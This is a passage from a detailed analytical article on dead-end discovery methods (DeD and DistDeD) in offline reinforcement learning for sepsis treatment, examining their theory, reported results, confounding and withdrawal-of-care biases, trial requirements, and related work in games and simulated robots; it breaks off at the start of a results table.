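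This creates a problem for the 2021 argument that records can support avoidance even when they cannot identify the best treatment. The quantity behind the cap is as informative as the best policy, so avoidance can require less data only if a rough estimate of that quantity is enough. Fatemi and colleagues addressed this in an appendix, in Proposition 1 and four remarks on it.

### How rough the estimates can be

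Let Q_D(s,a), without the star, be a learner's estimate. According to Proposition 1, the cap 1 + Q_D(s,a) satisfies the security condition if three things are true:

1. Every treatment in every dead-end has an estimate of exactly −1.
2. In all other states, no estimate is higher than the value obtained by looking one step ahead and using the learner's own estimates for the next state.
3. No estimate is above 0.

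The proof repeats the earlier calculation with estimates in place of true values. Looking one step ahead gives −P_D for the dead-ends, −F_D for immediate death, and an amount for the other states that the third condition ensures is never positive. The estimate is therefore at most −P_D − F_D, and the cap is no higher than the security condition allows.

Under the proposition, a learner can restrict a dangerous treatment without having accurate values for everything else. Suppose it has no information about the state that follows B and gives that state a value of 0, as though every patient there survived. Looking one step ahead from action A still gives −0.7 from the dead-end and immediate death alone. If the estimate for A is no higher than that, its cap is at most 0.30, as the condition requires. The 20 per cent loss in the later state does not affect the limit on A. Comparing B with a third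 treatment, however, would require finding out how many patients each of them loses later.

An estimate for A that is too low, such as −0.9, gives a stricter cap of 0.10, which is safe, but one that is too high, such as −0.5, gives a cap of 0.50, which breaks the condition. Estimates from records err in both directions. If 20 patients received A and the true danger is 70 per cent, there is about a 39 per cent chance that fewer than 14 will die or enter a dead-end, and a cap based on that share will be too loose. Proposition 1 does not account for this error because its one-step calculation uses the true probabilities.

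Overestimation, which arises because taking a maximum tends to select estimates that are too high by chance, also makes dangerous actions look safer than they are. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledged that it would break the second condition, and that the condition may fail when a neural network produces the estimates. They noted elsewhere that overestimation leads to fewer false alarms and more missed dangers.

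A learner can meet the second condition by assuming the doctors' actual care instead of the best possible care. It estimates how many patients die after treatment *a* followed by the ward's ordinary treatment. The resulting value cannot be higher than Q_D\*, and it satisfies the inequality exactly. The learner doesn't have to take a maximum or guess about untried treatments. But the caps become stricter and can conflict. If, in the worked example, 30 per cent of patients in the later state die under ordinary care instead of 20, the cap on A falls from 0.24 to 0.21 and the cap on B from 0.80 to 0.70. The caps then add up to 0.91, which is less than 1, so no policy can obey both.

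The first condition can be relaxed a little. If a learner estimates the value of dead-ends at −0.9 instead of −1, the limit on a treatment with an 80 per cent chance of leading to a dead-end rises from 20 to 28 per cent, and the limit on a treatment that is certain to lead to one rises from zero to 10 per cent.

### What to assume about untried treatments

The first condition is hard to meet when the records have gaps. A state's value is that of its best treatment, so a single treatment that nobody has tried can hide a dead-end.

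Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri started every value at 0, which they called a "presumption of innocence". This suits a learner that explores, because it will eventually try each action and correct its value. A learner limited to fixed records can't make that correction. Suppose doctors have tried 24 of the 25 dose pairs in a dead-end state, and every patient died. The untried pair still has a value of 0, so the state also has a value of 0, and a treatment that leads there looks harmless.

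Starting every value at −1 solves this problem. An untried treatment then counts as fatal, so a dead-end has the correct value before the learner sees any records. But an untried treatment that would have saved the patient also counts as fatal. In a typical ICU-Sepsis state, about three of the 25 dose pairs are supported. A learner that used only the records of those three would give the other 22 a cap of 0 without evidence against any of them. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledged that starting at −1 may raise more false alarms. It also removes the distinction between a treatment that is dangerous according to the records and one that has no records.

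### Is avoidance exponentially easier?

Fatemi and colleagues called avoidance "an exponentially smaller problem" than learning the best policy, "at least" for a learner that stores a separate value for each state and treatment and starts them all at −1. They reasoned that a dead-end leads only to other dead-ends or to death, so the values in this part of the problem do not depend on the values anywhere else. A learner can therefore get them right without working out what follows from all the other treatments. The number of possible treatment sequences grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Over three days, with 25 dose pairs every four hours, it is 25¹⁸, or about 1.5 × 10²⁵.

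There is good evidence that finding the best policy can be exponentially hard. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner whose records come from a policy that someone fixed in advance without knowing how the environment works. With *S* states, *A* actions and *H* decisions, the number of recorded episodes that it needs in the worst case, to come within ε of the best result, is at least proportional to

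A^min(S−1, H) / ε².

They also showed that a simple method comes close to this minimum. The number is still exponential in the worst case, even if the recorded policy is nearly optimal and the goal is only to halve the remaining shortfall.

The proof builds on a problem that resembles a combination lock. Suppose a patient needs five correct doses in a row, there are 25 options each time, and any wrong dose leads to a dead-end. If doctors choose at random, about one patient in 9.8 million receives all five correct doses. The records contain no recoveries until they include such a patient.

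But a learner does not always need many records when there are many possible sequences. Xiao and colleagues pointed out that if researchers can sample every state and action directly, as some simulators allow, the number of samples needed to find a nearly best policy grows only in proportion to S × A × H³ / ε², apart from logarithmic factors. The learner can study each decision separately and combine the results. The exponential growth comes from states that the policy that produced the records rarely reaches.

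The combination lock also tests the other half of the claim, that avoidance does not have this growth. If every value starts at −1, every dose has a cap of 0, including the correct first dose, so the learner satisfies the security condition without any records. To raise the correct first dose's cap, the learner needs a record of a survivor, which takes about 9.8 million patients on average, the same as for a learner looking for the best policy. Avoidance needs exponentially fewer patients here only if a rule that forbids every treatment counts as success.

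Starting the values at 0 gives a more useful result. Nearly all patients receive a wrong first dose, and if they then pass through the same few dead-end states, a few hundred records may cover every treatment there. The learner can then mark the 24 wrong first doses as fatal and find the right one by elimination. Learning the dangers takes few records in common states but many in rare ones, so the enormous saving in records at the first decision disappears by the fifth. Only one patient in 390,625 reaches the fifth decision without already being in a dead-end, so the records contain as little about the wrong fifth doses as about the right one.

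Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) made this idea more precise in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*. They argued that the problem of finding safe actions is "easier to solve" than that of finding the best one because safety is a yes-or-no question. In the strict version of their problem, an action is unsafe if it has any chance of causing damage, immediately or later, so a single instance of damage shows that it is unsafe. If an action causes damage 5 per cent of the time, the learner will find out after 20 tries on average, without having to estimate the 5 per cent.

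For sequences of decisions, they proved that the expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe combination of state and action is at most

(L + 1) × (S × A / ρ) × ln(S × A + 1).

Here *L* is the longest delay before damage can appear, and ρ is a lower bound on the probability of any transition that can occur. Castellano and colleagues assumed that the learner can sample any state and action. Under that assumption, the number of samples needed does not grow exponentially with the number of decisions, either for avoiding dangerous actions or for finding a nearly best policy. Avoidance may need fewer samples, but the bounds do not show an exponential difference.

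Their strict definition would also be useless in intensive care, where almost every treatment carries some risk of death and would count as unsafe. For single decisions, they studied a looser definition that tolerates damage up to a set rate. Under this definition, one bad outcome no longer proves an action unsafe. As in the other threshold problems, the number of tries needed depends on the gap between the rates the learner sets as acceptable and unacceptable.

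Microsoft wrote in its account for general readers that the method "provably requires exponentially less data than the standard methods", which goes further than the paper. Fatemi and colleagues remarked informally on the size of a learning problem, for a learner that keeps a table of values and starts them at −1. Microsoft's claim is about the amount of data, and it is applied to the working system, which uses neural networks. Proposition 1 establishes when an estimated cap is safe, but neither it nor its proof gives the number of patients a learner needs, and the paper has no theorem comparing that number with the number needed for the best policy.

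The evidence suggests that when a treatment is very dangerous and doctors have often used it, a learner can restrict it without accurate values for the alternatives, and so may need far fewer records. How well this works for real patients depends on the accuracy of the networks' estimates, which the proposition does not guarantee.

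## What has the method found in intensive-care records?

Fatemi and colleagues named their method Dead-end Discovery, or DeD, and tested it on the records of 19,611 Boston patients with sepsis, just under a tenth of whom died. They found that DeD's estimates help predict who will die. It is much harder to tell from the same records whether the treatments DeD flagged did any harm.

### Three networks and two thresholds

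The researchers trained three neural networks on three-quarters of the patients and reported results for a separate fifth, which included 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. The first network learns to compress each patient's history into the state by predicting the next set of measurements. The other two use the state to estimate Q_D and Q_R for each of the 25 dose pairs.

Because few four-hour steps end in death, the researchers gave the networks extra examples of those that do. Two of the 64 steps in each training batch came from a pool that contained only the last steps of patients who died. Depending on how long patients stayed, this made fatal steps roughly two to seven times as common in training as in the records. The extra examples tend to push the risk estimates up, while overestimation of values tends to push them down, so the estimates are better read as scores than as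 probabilities.

A treatment gets a red flag if Q_D is at most −0.25 and Q_R is at most 0.75. The limits for a yellow flag are looser, at −0.15 and 0.85. To flag a whole state, the researchers compared the median value of the 25 treatments with the same limits. The median is less sensitive than the maximum to a single extreme estimate, but it often depends on extrapolation too, because doctors rarely used most of the 25 treatments in any one state.

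A red flag is also much less severe than a dead-end, where every treatment has a value of −1. Taken literally, a median of −0.25 means that a patient has a 75 per cent chance of survival after the median treatment, and 12 of the 25 treatments may be safer. Fatemi and colleagues warned against treating red flags as exact dead-ends. They chose the limits from histograms of the test patients' values, so the error rates they reported for those patients are probably somewhat too low.

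### How often the flags appeared

The table shows the percentage of patients with a red flag at various times before the end of their records.

| Hours before the end | Treatment flagged: died | Treatment flagged: survived | State flagged: died | State flagged: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 48 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 24 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 10.6 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 12.8 | 0.4 | 14.7 | 0.2 |
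| 8 | 13.4 | 0.6 | 17.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 20.1 | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.3 |

The study found that a day before death, more than 12 per cent of the treatments given to patients who died had a red flag, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent. Two days before death, 2.7 per cent of these patients were already in an apparent dead-end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent. Lasting flags separated survivors from those who died more clearly: 0.5 per cent of survivors had a red flag for more than eight hours, while 32.6 per cent of those who died had one for a similar time.

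The reported percentages are based on small numbers of patients. The rounded figures correspond to about 30 of 246 patients at 24 hours and about 5 of 185 at 48 hours. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are therefore wide, at about 9 to 17 per cent at 24 hours and about 1 to 6 per cent at 48 hours.

The two value networks also disagreed often. If both were exact, they would flag the same treatments, because the chance of death and the chance of survival add up to one. Among patients who died and whose treatment at least one network had flagged, the two agreed on about 59 per cent at 24 hours and about 24 per cent at 48 hours. Requiring both networks to raise a flag roughly halved the false positives at 24 hours but also missed some patients.

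The table also depends on hindsight, because its times are measured back from the end of each record, and nobody on a ward knows that a patient is 24 hours from death. A doctor would see a new reading every four hours, and each one could raise a false alarm.

Finally, a flagged treatment may still be the best one available, because every option can be over the limit for a very sick patient. In the table, at least 4.4 per cent of the patients who died were in a flagged state but receiving an unflagged treatment eight hours before death. The networks scored those treatments above the median for the patient's state.

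### The 2023 extension

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) modified DeD to create DistDeD in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*. DistDeD estimates the whole distribution of outcomes for each treatment, rather than only the average as DeD does, and rates the treatment by the worst part of that distribution.

The measure is called *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. For a fraction α, it is the average of the worst α of the outcomes. With α = 0.1, the researchers drew 1,000 values from the network's estimated distribution for a treatment, sorted them and averaged the lowest 100. The average of the worst outcomes cannot be higher than the average of them all, so

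CVaR_α(s,a) ≤ Q_D(s,a).

A cap of 1 + CVaR is therefore at least as strict as DeD's cap of 1 + Q_D, so it satisfies the security condition whenever DeD's cap does.

The second change is a penalty taken from conservative Q-learning. During training, it lowers the values of treatments that doctors did not give, relative to those they gave. A treatment with little evidence behind it should then no longer look safe just because the network overestimated its value.

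Killian and colleagues used 6,188 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, of whom 836 died. MIMIC-IV is a newer database from the same hospital as MIMIC-III, and the two cover overlapping years. The researchers recorded the patients' condition every hour instead of every four hours. On average, DistDeD raised a warning ten hours earlier than DeD. In the Life-Gate game, its warning came three steps earlier.

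They tested the two changes separately to find out what each contributed. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher-risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate per treatment | 0.663 (DeD) | 0.769 |
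| Whole distribution | 0.774 | 0.791 (DistDeD) |

Either change alone raises the AUC by about 0.11, but both together raise it by only 0.13. Only 167 patients in the test set died, which gives each AUC a margin of error of about 0.04, so the ranking of the three improved versions is uncertain. The paper's main text describes the figures for the distributional versions as averages over all settings of α, but its appendix describes them as results from the best setting.

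Some of DistDeD's advantage over DeD may come from tuning. Killian and colleagues ran 100 trials to find DistDeD's best settings, but the learning rate and network size they list for DeD are those of the 2021 study. DistDeD's performance also depended on the weight of the penalty. The best weight was 0.035, and with weights above 0.2, DistDeD did worse than DeD.

Both methods were also trained on less data, which is relevant to the claim that avoidance suits limited records. With a tenth of the training patients (about 464, of whom about 63 died), DeD's best AUC was 0.535, barely better than guessing. DistDeD scored 0.685, higher than DeD did with all the data. DeD therefore needed thousands of patients to distinguish those who died from those who survived even moderately well, and the learning method mattered as much as the number of patients.

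### What the worst tenth adds

CVaR is useful when outcomes vary in size, as losses on an investment do. Here there are only two outcomes, −1 for death and 0 for survival. If the probability of death after a treatment is *p*, the exact result is

CVaR_α = −min(1, p/α).

For example, if a treatment carries a 5 per cent risk of death, five out of 100 outcomes are −1 and 95 are 0. The worst ten are the five deaths and five survivals, so their average is −0.5, which was also DistDeD's threshold for Q_D. With exact values and α = 0.1, DistDeD would flag a state whenever the median treatment carried a risk of at least 5 per cent. DeD could do the same if its threshold were moved to −0.05.

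In this problem, the exact distribution adds no information to the average, so the better ranking that Killian and colleagues found must come from how the networks learn. A small α can discard information, because every risk of 10 per cent or more becomes −1 when α = 0.1. Using this value as a cap would ban every treatment with such a risk, leaving doctors with no permitted treatment for many patients in septic shock.

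### Earlier warnings and more false alarms

Lowering α produces earlier warnings partly because it produces more warnings overall. The table includes flags raised at any time during a stay. Its last column is calculated from the share of patients without a flag, which Killian and colleagues reported. DeD used its yellow limits in this comparison.

| Method | Patients who died and had a flag | Survivors who had a flag | Death rate among flagged patients |
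|---|---|---|---|
| DeD | 41% | 11% | 37% |
| DistDeD, α = 1 | 58% | 16% | 36% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.5 | 77% | 34% | 26% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.1 | 91% | 70% | 17% |

DeD missed 59 per cent of the patients who died, which surprised Killian and colleagues. With α = 0.1, DistDeD missed only 9 per cent, but it flagged 70 per cent of the survivors. About 13.5 per cent of all the test patients died, compared with about 17 per cent of those flagged at this setting and about 4 per cent of those not flagged, so the absence of a flag is more informative than a flag.

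DistDeD also warned earlier than DeD by similar margins for survivors and for patients who died, so some of the extra warning time comes from earlier false alarms. The AUC results are better evidence of progress because they compare the methods across all thresholds. The right threshold depends on how harmful missed warnings and false alarms are.

### A helpful drug that looks deadly

All these scores measure how well the method predicts death, and a prediction can be accurate even when it relies on signs unrelated to the cause of death. *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features*, a study of patients in septic shock, presents a model that predicts whether their blood pressure will stabilise after they start a vasopressor. It describes the model as a tool for sorting patients by risk, not for measuring their response to the drug.

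Accounts of DeD have not always distinguished between the two. Fatemi and colleagues wrote that 12 per cent of treatments given to terminally ill patients "reduce their chances of survival". MIT EECS's *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, a university news article, called those treatments "detrimental". Microsoft was more careful and said they "could be" detrimental, but it also raised the prospect of saving tens of thousands of lives a year. It put annual sepsis deaths in American hospitals at more than 200,000. Twelve per cent of 200,000 is 24,000, so to save tens of thousands of lives, a different treatment would have to save most of the flagged patients.

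A treatment can predict death even when it lowers the risk of dying, as in this made-up example. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded state, but half are much sicker than the rest, which doctors can see at the bedside but nobody records. A high dose of vasopressor lowers the death rate in both groups. The doctors give it to 90 per cent of the sicker patients and 10 per cent of the others.

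| | Less sick | Sicker | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low dose | 36 of 450 died (8%) | 30 of 50 died (60%) | 66 of 500 died (13%) |
| High dose | 3 of 50 died (6%) | 225 of 450 died (50%) | 228 of 500 died (46%) |

The records contain only the last column, where the high dose appears to more than triple the death rate. A learner with these records would estimate the high dose's Q_D at −0.46 and give it a red flag, but would not flag the low dose. Yet 280 patients would die if all received the high dose, compared with 340 if all received the low dose. The doctors' choices led to 294 deaths, so heeding the warning and giving everyone the low dose would lead to 46 more.

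Epidemiologists call this problem *confounding by indication*, because the reason for giving the drug is also a reason to expect a bad outcome. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help. With a million patients, the high dose would still have a death rate of 46 per cent in the records, and the learner would reach the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error.

A second study of DeD found the same pattern. In *Raising High-Risk Awareness in Hemodynamic Treatment with Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) applied the method to 7,792 patients with septic shock from MIMIC-IV, a quarter of whom died. A day before death, DeD flagged 8.3 per cent of the treatments given to patients who died, against 0.7 per cent for survivors. Four hours before death, the figures were 29.7 and 2.1 per cent. Yang and colleagues noted that the patients who died had received higher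 doses of fluid and vasopressor "due to their complex conditions".

They also described one patient whose doctor gave a high dose of vasopressor to stop a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The patient then got worse and the system raised an alarm. They took this sequence as a sign that the method works, but it would also occur if the drug had helped a little, but not enough to overcome the underlying disease.

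### Were the two groups alike before the flag?

To address this objection, Fatemi and colleagues compared test patients who had at least 24 hours of records before their first flag, red or yellow, and at least 16 hours after it. Of these, 77 survived and 74 died. The two groups had very similar estimated values and organ-failure scores before the flag, but diverged afterwards. The researchers concluded that this "rejects the argument that survivors and nonsurvivors are inherently different", and suggested that the choice of treatment may have played a part.

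The similarity is evidence against one simple explanation, that the patients who died were already far sicker by every recorded measure. But it cannot rule out differences that nobody recorded. In the example above, all 1,000 patients have the same state and therefore the same estimated value, although half are much sicker than the others. In the same way, two patients in intensive care could have similar measurements until one suddenly declines from an infection that doctors had not yet found.

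How the researchers chose and aligned the patients also makes the groups look alike. They lined everyone up at the first flag, so no patient in either group could have been flagged earlier. The 77 survivors were under 3 per cent of all survivors in the test set, while the 74 patients who died were 26 per cent of all deaths. Survivors who are flagged are an unusually sick minority, so it isn't surprising that they resembled patients who later died. With groups this small, a difference of less than about half a standard deviation would often go undetected.

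Estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. The extra treatment may have harmed the patients, or the doctors may have been reacting to patients who were already getting worse. Killian told MIT EECS that the model detects a decline almost eight hours before a doctor does, but the sharp rise in doses suggests that the doctors had already noticed something. The state also includes the last treatment, so the networks can learn that a large dose signals a worried doctor.

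Fatemi and colleagues also found that the treatment given had a lower estimated value than the fifth-best of the 25 options, which they took as a sign that better treatments were available. The same networks estimated both values. If confounding makes high doses look dangerous, this gap will appear even when the doctor has chosen well. Doctors may also have rarely tried some of the higher-scoring options.

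### Deaths that follow a decision to stop treatment

Many deaths in intensive care occur after doctors and families agree to stop life support or not to add to it. *Simplified Acute Physiology Score II as Predictor of Mortality* cites a French study of several hospitals in which 52 per cent of intensive-care deaths followed such a decision. Fatemi and colleagues' definition of death includes these cases.

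Stopping treatment can make a state look like a dead-end when it isn't one. Suppose doctors stop life support for 60 of 100 patients in some state, and all 60 die. Of the 40 who continue treatment, 20 survive. The records show 80 deaths. If the 60 had the same chances as the 40, treating all 100 would have saved 50. The 60 were probably sicker, so the true number is likely between 20 and 50. The learner cannot estimate that number, because its actions are 25 dose pairs, which don't include taking a patient off a ventilator.

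The 2021 study gives detailed histories of three patients who died, and the notes for all three mention a decision not to resuscitate or a move to comfort care. Fatemi and colleagues took such notes as confirmation that dead-ends exist. For the patient in the main text, the estimated values fell suddenly between the fifth and sixth steps. At the sixth step, a nurse wrote that blood pressure had dropped after a breathing tube went in, and that the family might choose comfort care when the patient's brother arrived. The method's warning therefore came at about the same time as the staff's doubts. The notes show that the staff expected death, but they don't establish that treatment could not have prevented it.

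Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, tested whether doctors' decisions to withdraw treatment affected models trained on MIMIC-III. Guidelines call for more support when blood lactate rises, but doctors withdraw vasopressors when they switch a patient to comfort care, and the records do not label that switch. Ren and Liao raised only the recorded lactate in the test data and compared two models' recommendations. A model trained to imitate doctors reduced its recommended treatment by about 15 per cent at moderate to high lactate, while their own model, which was not given past treatments, increased it by about 10 per cent.

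The imitating model nevertheless scored better on both standard measures, so those measures did not reveal the problem. Neither model was DeD, and without labels for comfort care Ren and Liao could only infer the cause. But the problem is a particular concern for DeD, because its training oversamples the last step before death, when treatment is probably withdrawn most often. The resulting error would make low doses look deadly for the sickest patients. Confounding by indication makes high doses look deadly too, and nobody can say in advance which error will be larger in a given state.

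Researchers can at least test how much their results depend on patients whose life support was withdrawn. *Predicting 30-day mortality in intensive care unit patients*, a stroke study, repeated its analysis without the patients who were probably in this group and found similar results. Fatemi and colleagues did not report such a check.

### Better histories and limits on hidden bias

If nurses recorded what the doctors saw in the vasopressor example, a learner could compare the sicker patients with one another and find that the high dose helps. Richer histories reduce confounding, and DeD already uses the course of a patient's illness instead of a single reading. Fatemi and colleagues suggested adding illnesses patients had before admission. Each new variable can remove some of the bias, but no one can tell from the records whether an important one is still missing.

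Another approach is to calculate how wrong the answer could be. Let *e* be the share of patients in a state who received a treatment and *m* their death rate. If everyone in that state had received it, the death rate would lie between

*e* × *m* and *e* × *m* + (1 − *e*).

The lower limit assumes that all the patients who did not receive the treatment would have survived if they had, and the upper limit assumes that they would all have died. In the example, the death rate is between 23 and 73 per cent for the high dose and between 7 and 57 per cent for the low dose. These ranges overlap too much to show which dose is better. The records also do not prove that the high dose's death rate exceeds a 25 per cent threshold, because its lower limit is 23 per cent.

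The same formula gives a firm answer when a treatment is common and very deadly. If 90 per cent of patients in a state received a dose and half of them died, then at least 45 per cent of all patients in that state would have died if everyone had received it, whatever the doctors knew and did not record. This fits the 2021 argument well because it shows danger without ranking the alternatives, though every alternative might be even worse. The limits also widen quickly for a sequence of decisions, because fewer patients follow any given course of treatment to the end.

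Narrower limits require an assumption about the strength of the hidden factor. If a treatment appears to multiply the risk of death by R, an unrecorded factor could explain the whole effect only if it were linked to both the treatment and death by a ratio of at least

R + √(R(R − 1)).

In the example, R is 3.45 and the result is about 6.4. The hidden severity exceeds even this high value. The sicker patients make up 90 per cent of the high-dose group and 10 per cent of the low-dose group, a ratio of 9, and their death rate is at least 7.5 times as high as the other patients'. A similar calculation in the vasopressin study by Kalimouttou and colleagues gave only 1.46. Nobody has published such a figure for DeD's flags.

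Methods designed to estimate causal effects have the same weakness. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) checks whether the records cover enough patients for each strategy it compares. It found that one strategy did significantly better than what doctors had done, but warned that unmeasured differences in later care could bias the result. Part of the difference came from patients dying after discharge instead of in intensive care. The definition of survival also matters for DeD, because Fatemi and colleagues counted patients as survivors unless they died within 48 hours of their last reading.

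### What a trial would need

A randomised trial would avoid hidden confounding, because chance would decide who gets which treatment. But it would have to be very large if it enrolled every patient with sepsis. Suppose the warnings prevented a quarter of the deaths in which DeD had flagged the patient's treatment a day earlier. Overall mortality would then fall from 9.6 to 9.3 per cent, and the trial would need about 157,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

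A trial would need far fewer patients if it enrolled only those DeD flagged. In the 2023 comparison, 37 per cent of flagged patients died. If showing the flag to doctors cut that rate by a quarter, about 400 patients in each group would be enough. DeD flagged 15 per cent of patients, so hospitals would have to monitor about 5,300 to find those 800. This trial would test whether the warnings help. Testing whether a flagged dose is itself harmful would require doctors to choose at random between that dose and another, which they could do only where both seemed reasonable.

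### Replications, follow-ups and clinical use

By December 2026, nobody had reported a trial of DeD or DistDeD, or their use in patient care. Yang and colleagues come closest to an independent replication. They were a separate team and studied a different group of patients, but from the same Boston hospital, and they too chose their thresholds using the test patients. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that they had neither tested DeD at another hospital nor asked clinicians to review the treatments it advised against, and no published study has done either since.

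Other teams have shown that such a test is possible. The blood-pressure model described earlier was trained on MIMIC-IV and validated on eICU, an independent database. It ranked patients about as well in eICU as in MIMIC-IV, although its predicted probabilities were somewhat inaccurate there.

*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) describes a related method that learns from sepsis and ventilator records which states and doses a policy should avoid. With the learned limits, its sepsis policy never chose doses that were too high or changed too suddenly. This shows that the policy obeyed the limits, but the test did not involve treating new patients. Sivaraman and colleagues showed physicians options to avoid, but used a different model.

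Killian and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were working with clinicians to apply DistDeD to healthcare problems. They made no causal claims about its effects and called it a proof of concept that was not ready for immediate use. Microsoft says that DeD is for research only and that its effects on doctors' decisions and on patients have not been studied.

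## Does the rule work outside medicine?

Researchers first used the cap to help software learn games, and later applied similar ideas to simulated robots and language models. Failure does little harm in these settings, so the experiments could be far larger than any on hospital records. But a success there supports the 2021 argument only if the software had to learn to recognise danger from limited records. If it could fail without limit, or was given the rules, the result shows only that avoiding failure is useful.

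### Crossing a bridge at random

Some tasks have many dead-ends and a reward far from the start. Fatemi and colleagues called this combination the "bridge effect" in 2019, because it resembles crossing a narrow bridge by taking random steps. The patent application by Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri defines it more exactly as the case where, after any number of steps greater than one, a random player is more likely to have entered a dead-end than to have reached a reward.

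In a simplified version, the bridge has 25 positions, and at each one the player can step forward or fall off. A player that moves at random crosses about once in 33.6 million attempts. If the only reward is on the far side, an ordinary learner receives nothing that distinguishes the two moves until it has crossed once. A capped learner also records −1 for every fall. If it learns from one fall that a move is fatal, it falls at most once from each position and crosses by its 26th attempt.

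The game in the experiments was harder, because a player who had fallen kept making useless moves for a random number of steps before the game ended. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri tested a "secure random walk", which picks moves at random in proportion to their caps. They compared it with three standard ways of exploring: making a random move 10 per cent of the time, favouring moves with higher estimated values, and favouring moves that the learner has rarely tried. On bridges of 11 to 15 steps, the standard methods could need millions of attempts. The secure random walk learned to cross a bridge of 25 steps in fewer than 3,000. It learned fastest when it never stopped exploring to use what it already knew.

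The cap in this game helps the learner find the best action. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri proved that ordinary Q-learning still converges to the best policy as long as the capped learner keeps returning to every state that is not a dead-end.

The saving also depends on the learner being able to choose its next attempt. If it had to learn from the records of 3,000 random players on the simplified bridge, the most successful player would typically get 11 or 12 steps across, so the records would contain nothing about the dangers beyond that point.

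The 2019 paper also compared the secure random walk with standard methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player must make long sequences of correct moves before scoring. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) had already presented a different method that solved the game, and reported that the best earlier algorithm averaged 11,347 points and completed the first level in only one of ten tries. Scores on this game are a poor guide to exploration methods in general. The methods that do best on it often do worse on easier Atari games than methods that just make occasional random moves, and some of the gains may come from changes to the neural networks. The bridge game gives clearer evidence about the cap because little else differs between the methods.

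### Removing suicidal moves in Pommerman

In the video game Pommerman, four players start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board and try to blow one another up. A bomb explodes ten steps after a player drops it and can kill that player too. In *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) calculated how often a bomb kills the player who dropped it if that player then moves at random.

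On a typical starting board, a player moving at random has about a 40 per cent chance of dying with each bomb it places. It may need eight bombs to clear a path to the opponents, and its chance of surviving all eight is 1.7 per cent. Even in the middle of an empty board, the chance of death is 16 per cent per bomb. In a corridor as long as the blast, only one of the 5⁹ (about two million) possible sequences of moves leads to safety. When a random player wins, the opponents have often blown themselves up, so the learner credits its own moves with a win they did not cause.

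Gao and colleagues wrote a module that removes fatal moves before the learner chooses. For each move, it compares the number of steps the player would then need to reach a square outside every blast with the time left before a bomb goes off, and deletes the move if the player would be too late. The module never deletes the best move as long as the whole board is visible and the bombs and opponents stay still.

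The same neural network trained with and without the module against opponents that never moved. Both versions received small rewards for useful steps such as blasting through a wooden wall. Without the module, these rewards were not enough, and the network never won in about 400,000 games over five days. With it, the network learned to win within 80,000 games.

The trained network then played SimpleAgent, a standard opponent with hand-written rules. It won 42 per cent of its games against three copies of SimpleAgent, where a player as strong as SimpleAgent would win 25 per cent. It also won 70 per cent of its team games. An early version, after further training, came second among the learning players in a 2018 competition. The strongest player in that competition used search and no learning.

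Pommerman is good evidence that avoiding disaster can make an otherwise impossible learning problem manageable. It doesn't show whether danger can be recognised from records, because the module calculated danger from the rules of the game. A hospital could build a similar module only for dangers that medicine already understands, such as a dose known to be lethal. The module also bans moves outright, so it doesn't test a cap that tightens as risk rises.

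### A second driver for robots

Zhang and colleagues worked on simulated robots that must reach a target without entering hazardous areas. They used a *task policy*, which chooses moves to reach the target without regard for safety, and a *recovery policy*, which chooses moves only to avoid the hazardous areas. Before each step, a neural network estimates the danger of the task policy's proposed move. If the estimate is above a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the move instead.

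An earlier method, Recovery RL, had the same two policies but estimated the danger of a proposed move as the probability of a violation if the *task policy* stayed in charge afterward. The task policy is incompetent at the start of training, so almost every move looks dangerous. The system blocks these moves, so the task policy gets no practice and the estimated danger stays high.

Zhang and colleagues compared this to a learner driver who keeps leaving the road on narrow lanes and concludes that they are too dangerous to try. With an instructor who can take over, the learner can practise there. Suppose the learner would crash 40 per cent of the time after entering a lane, the instructor would crash 2 per cent of the time, and the highest crash risk allowed is 10 per cent. Recovery RL forbids the lane because it uses the learner's crash rate, but a system that uses the instructor's rate allows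 it.

In symbols, let C(s,a) be the estimated danger of action *a* in state *s*. The ideal recovery policy is the safest policy possible, so

C_recovery(s,a) ≤ C_task(s,a).

Every action that passes the old test therefore passes the new one, and usually some other actions do too. Q_D\* in the 2021 method uses the same idea, because it assumes the best possible care after each treatment.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that their test can find dead-ends exactly if the same action in the same state always has the same result. They assumed that every dead-end leads to a violation within *H* steps, and they discounted the danger by a factor γ per step. An action that leads into a dead-end then has a danger of at least γᴴ, while an action that leads to a safe state has a danger of 0, so a threshold of γᴴ separates them. With γ = 0.9 and *H* = 10, the threshold is about 0.35. The proof does not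 cover intensive care, where the same treatment can have different results.

The team trained the recovery policy on two million recorded steps. Half came from an ordinary learner in training and half from random moves, which they added to capture many kinds of failure. They then let the task policy practise in the simulator. The table shows the results on one of the harder tasks, steering a simple robot around hazards.

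| Method | Average reward | Test episodes with a violation | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|
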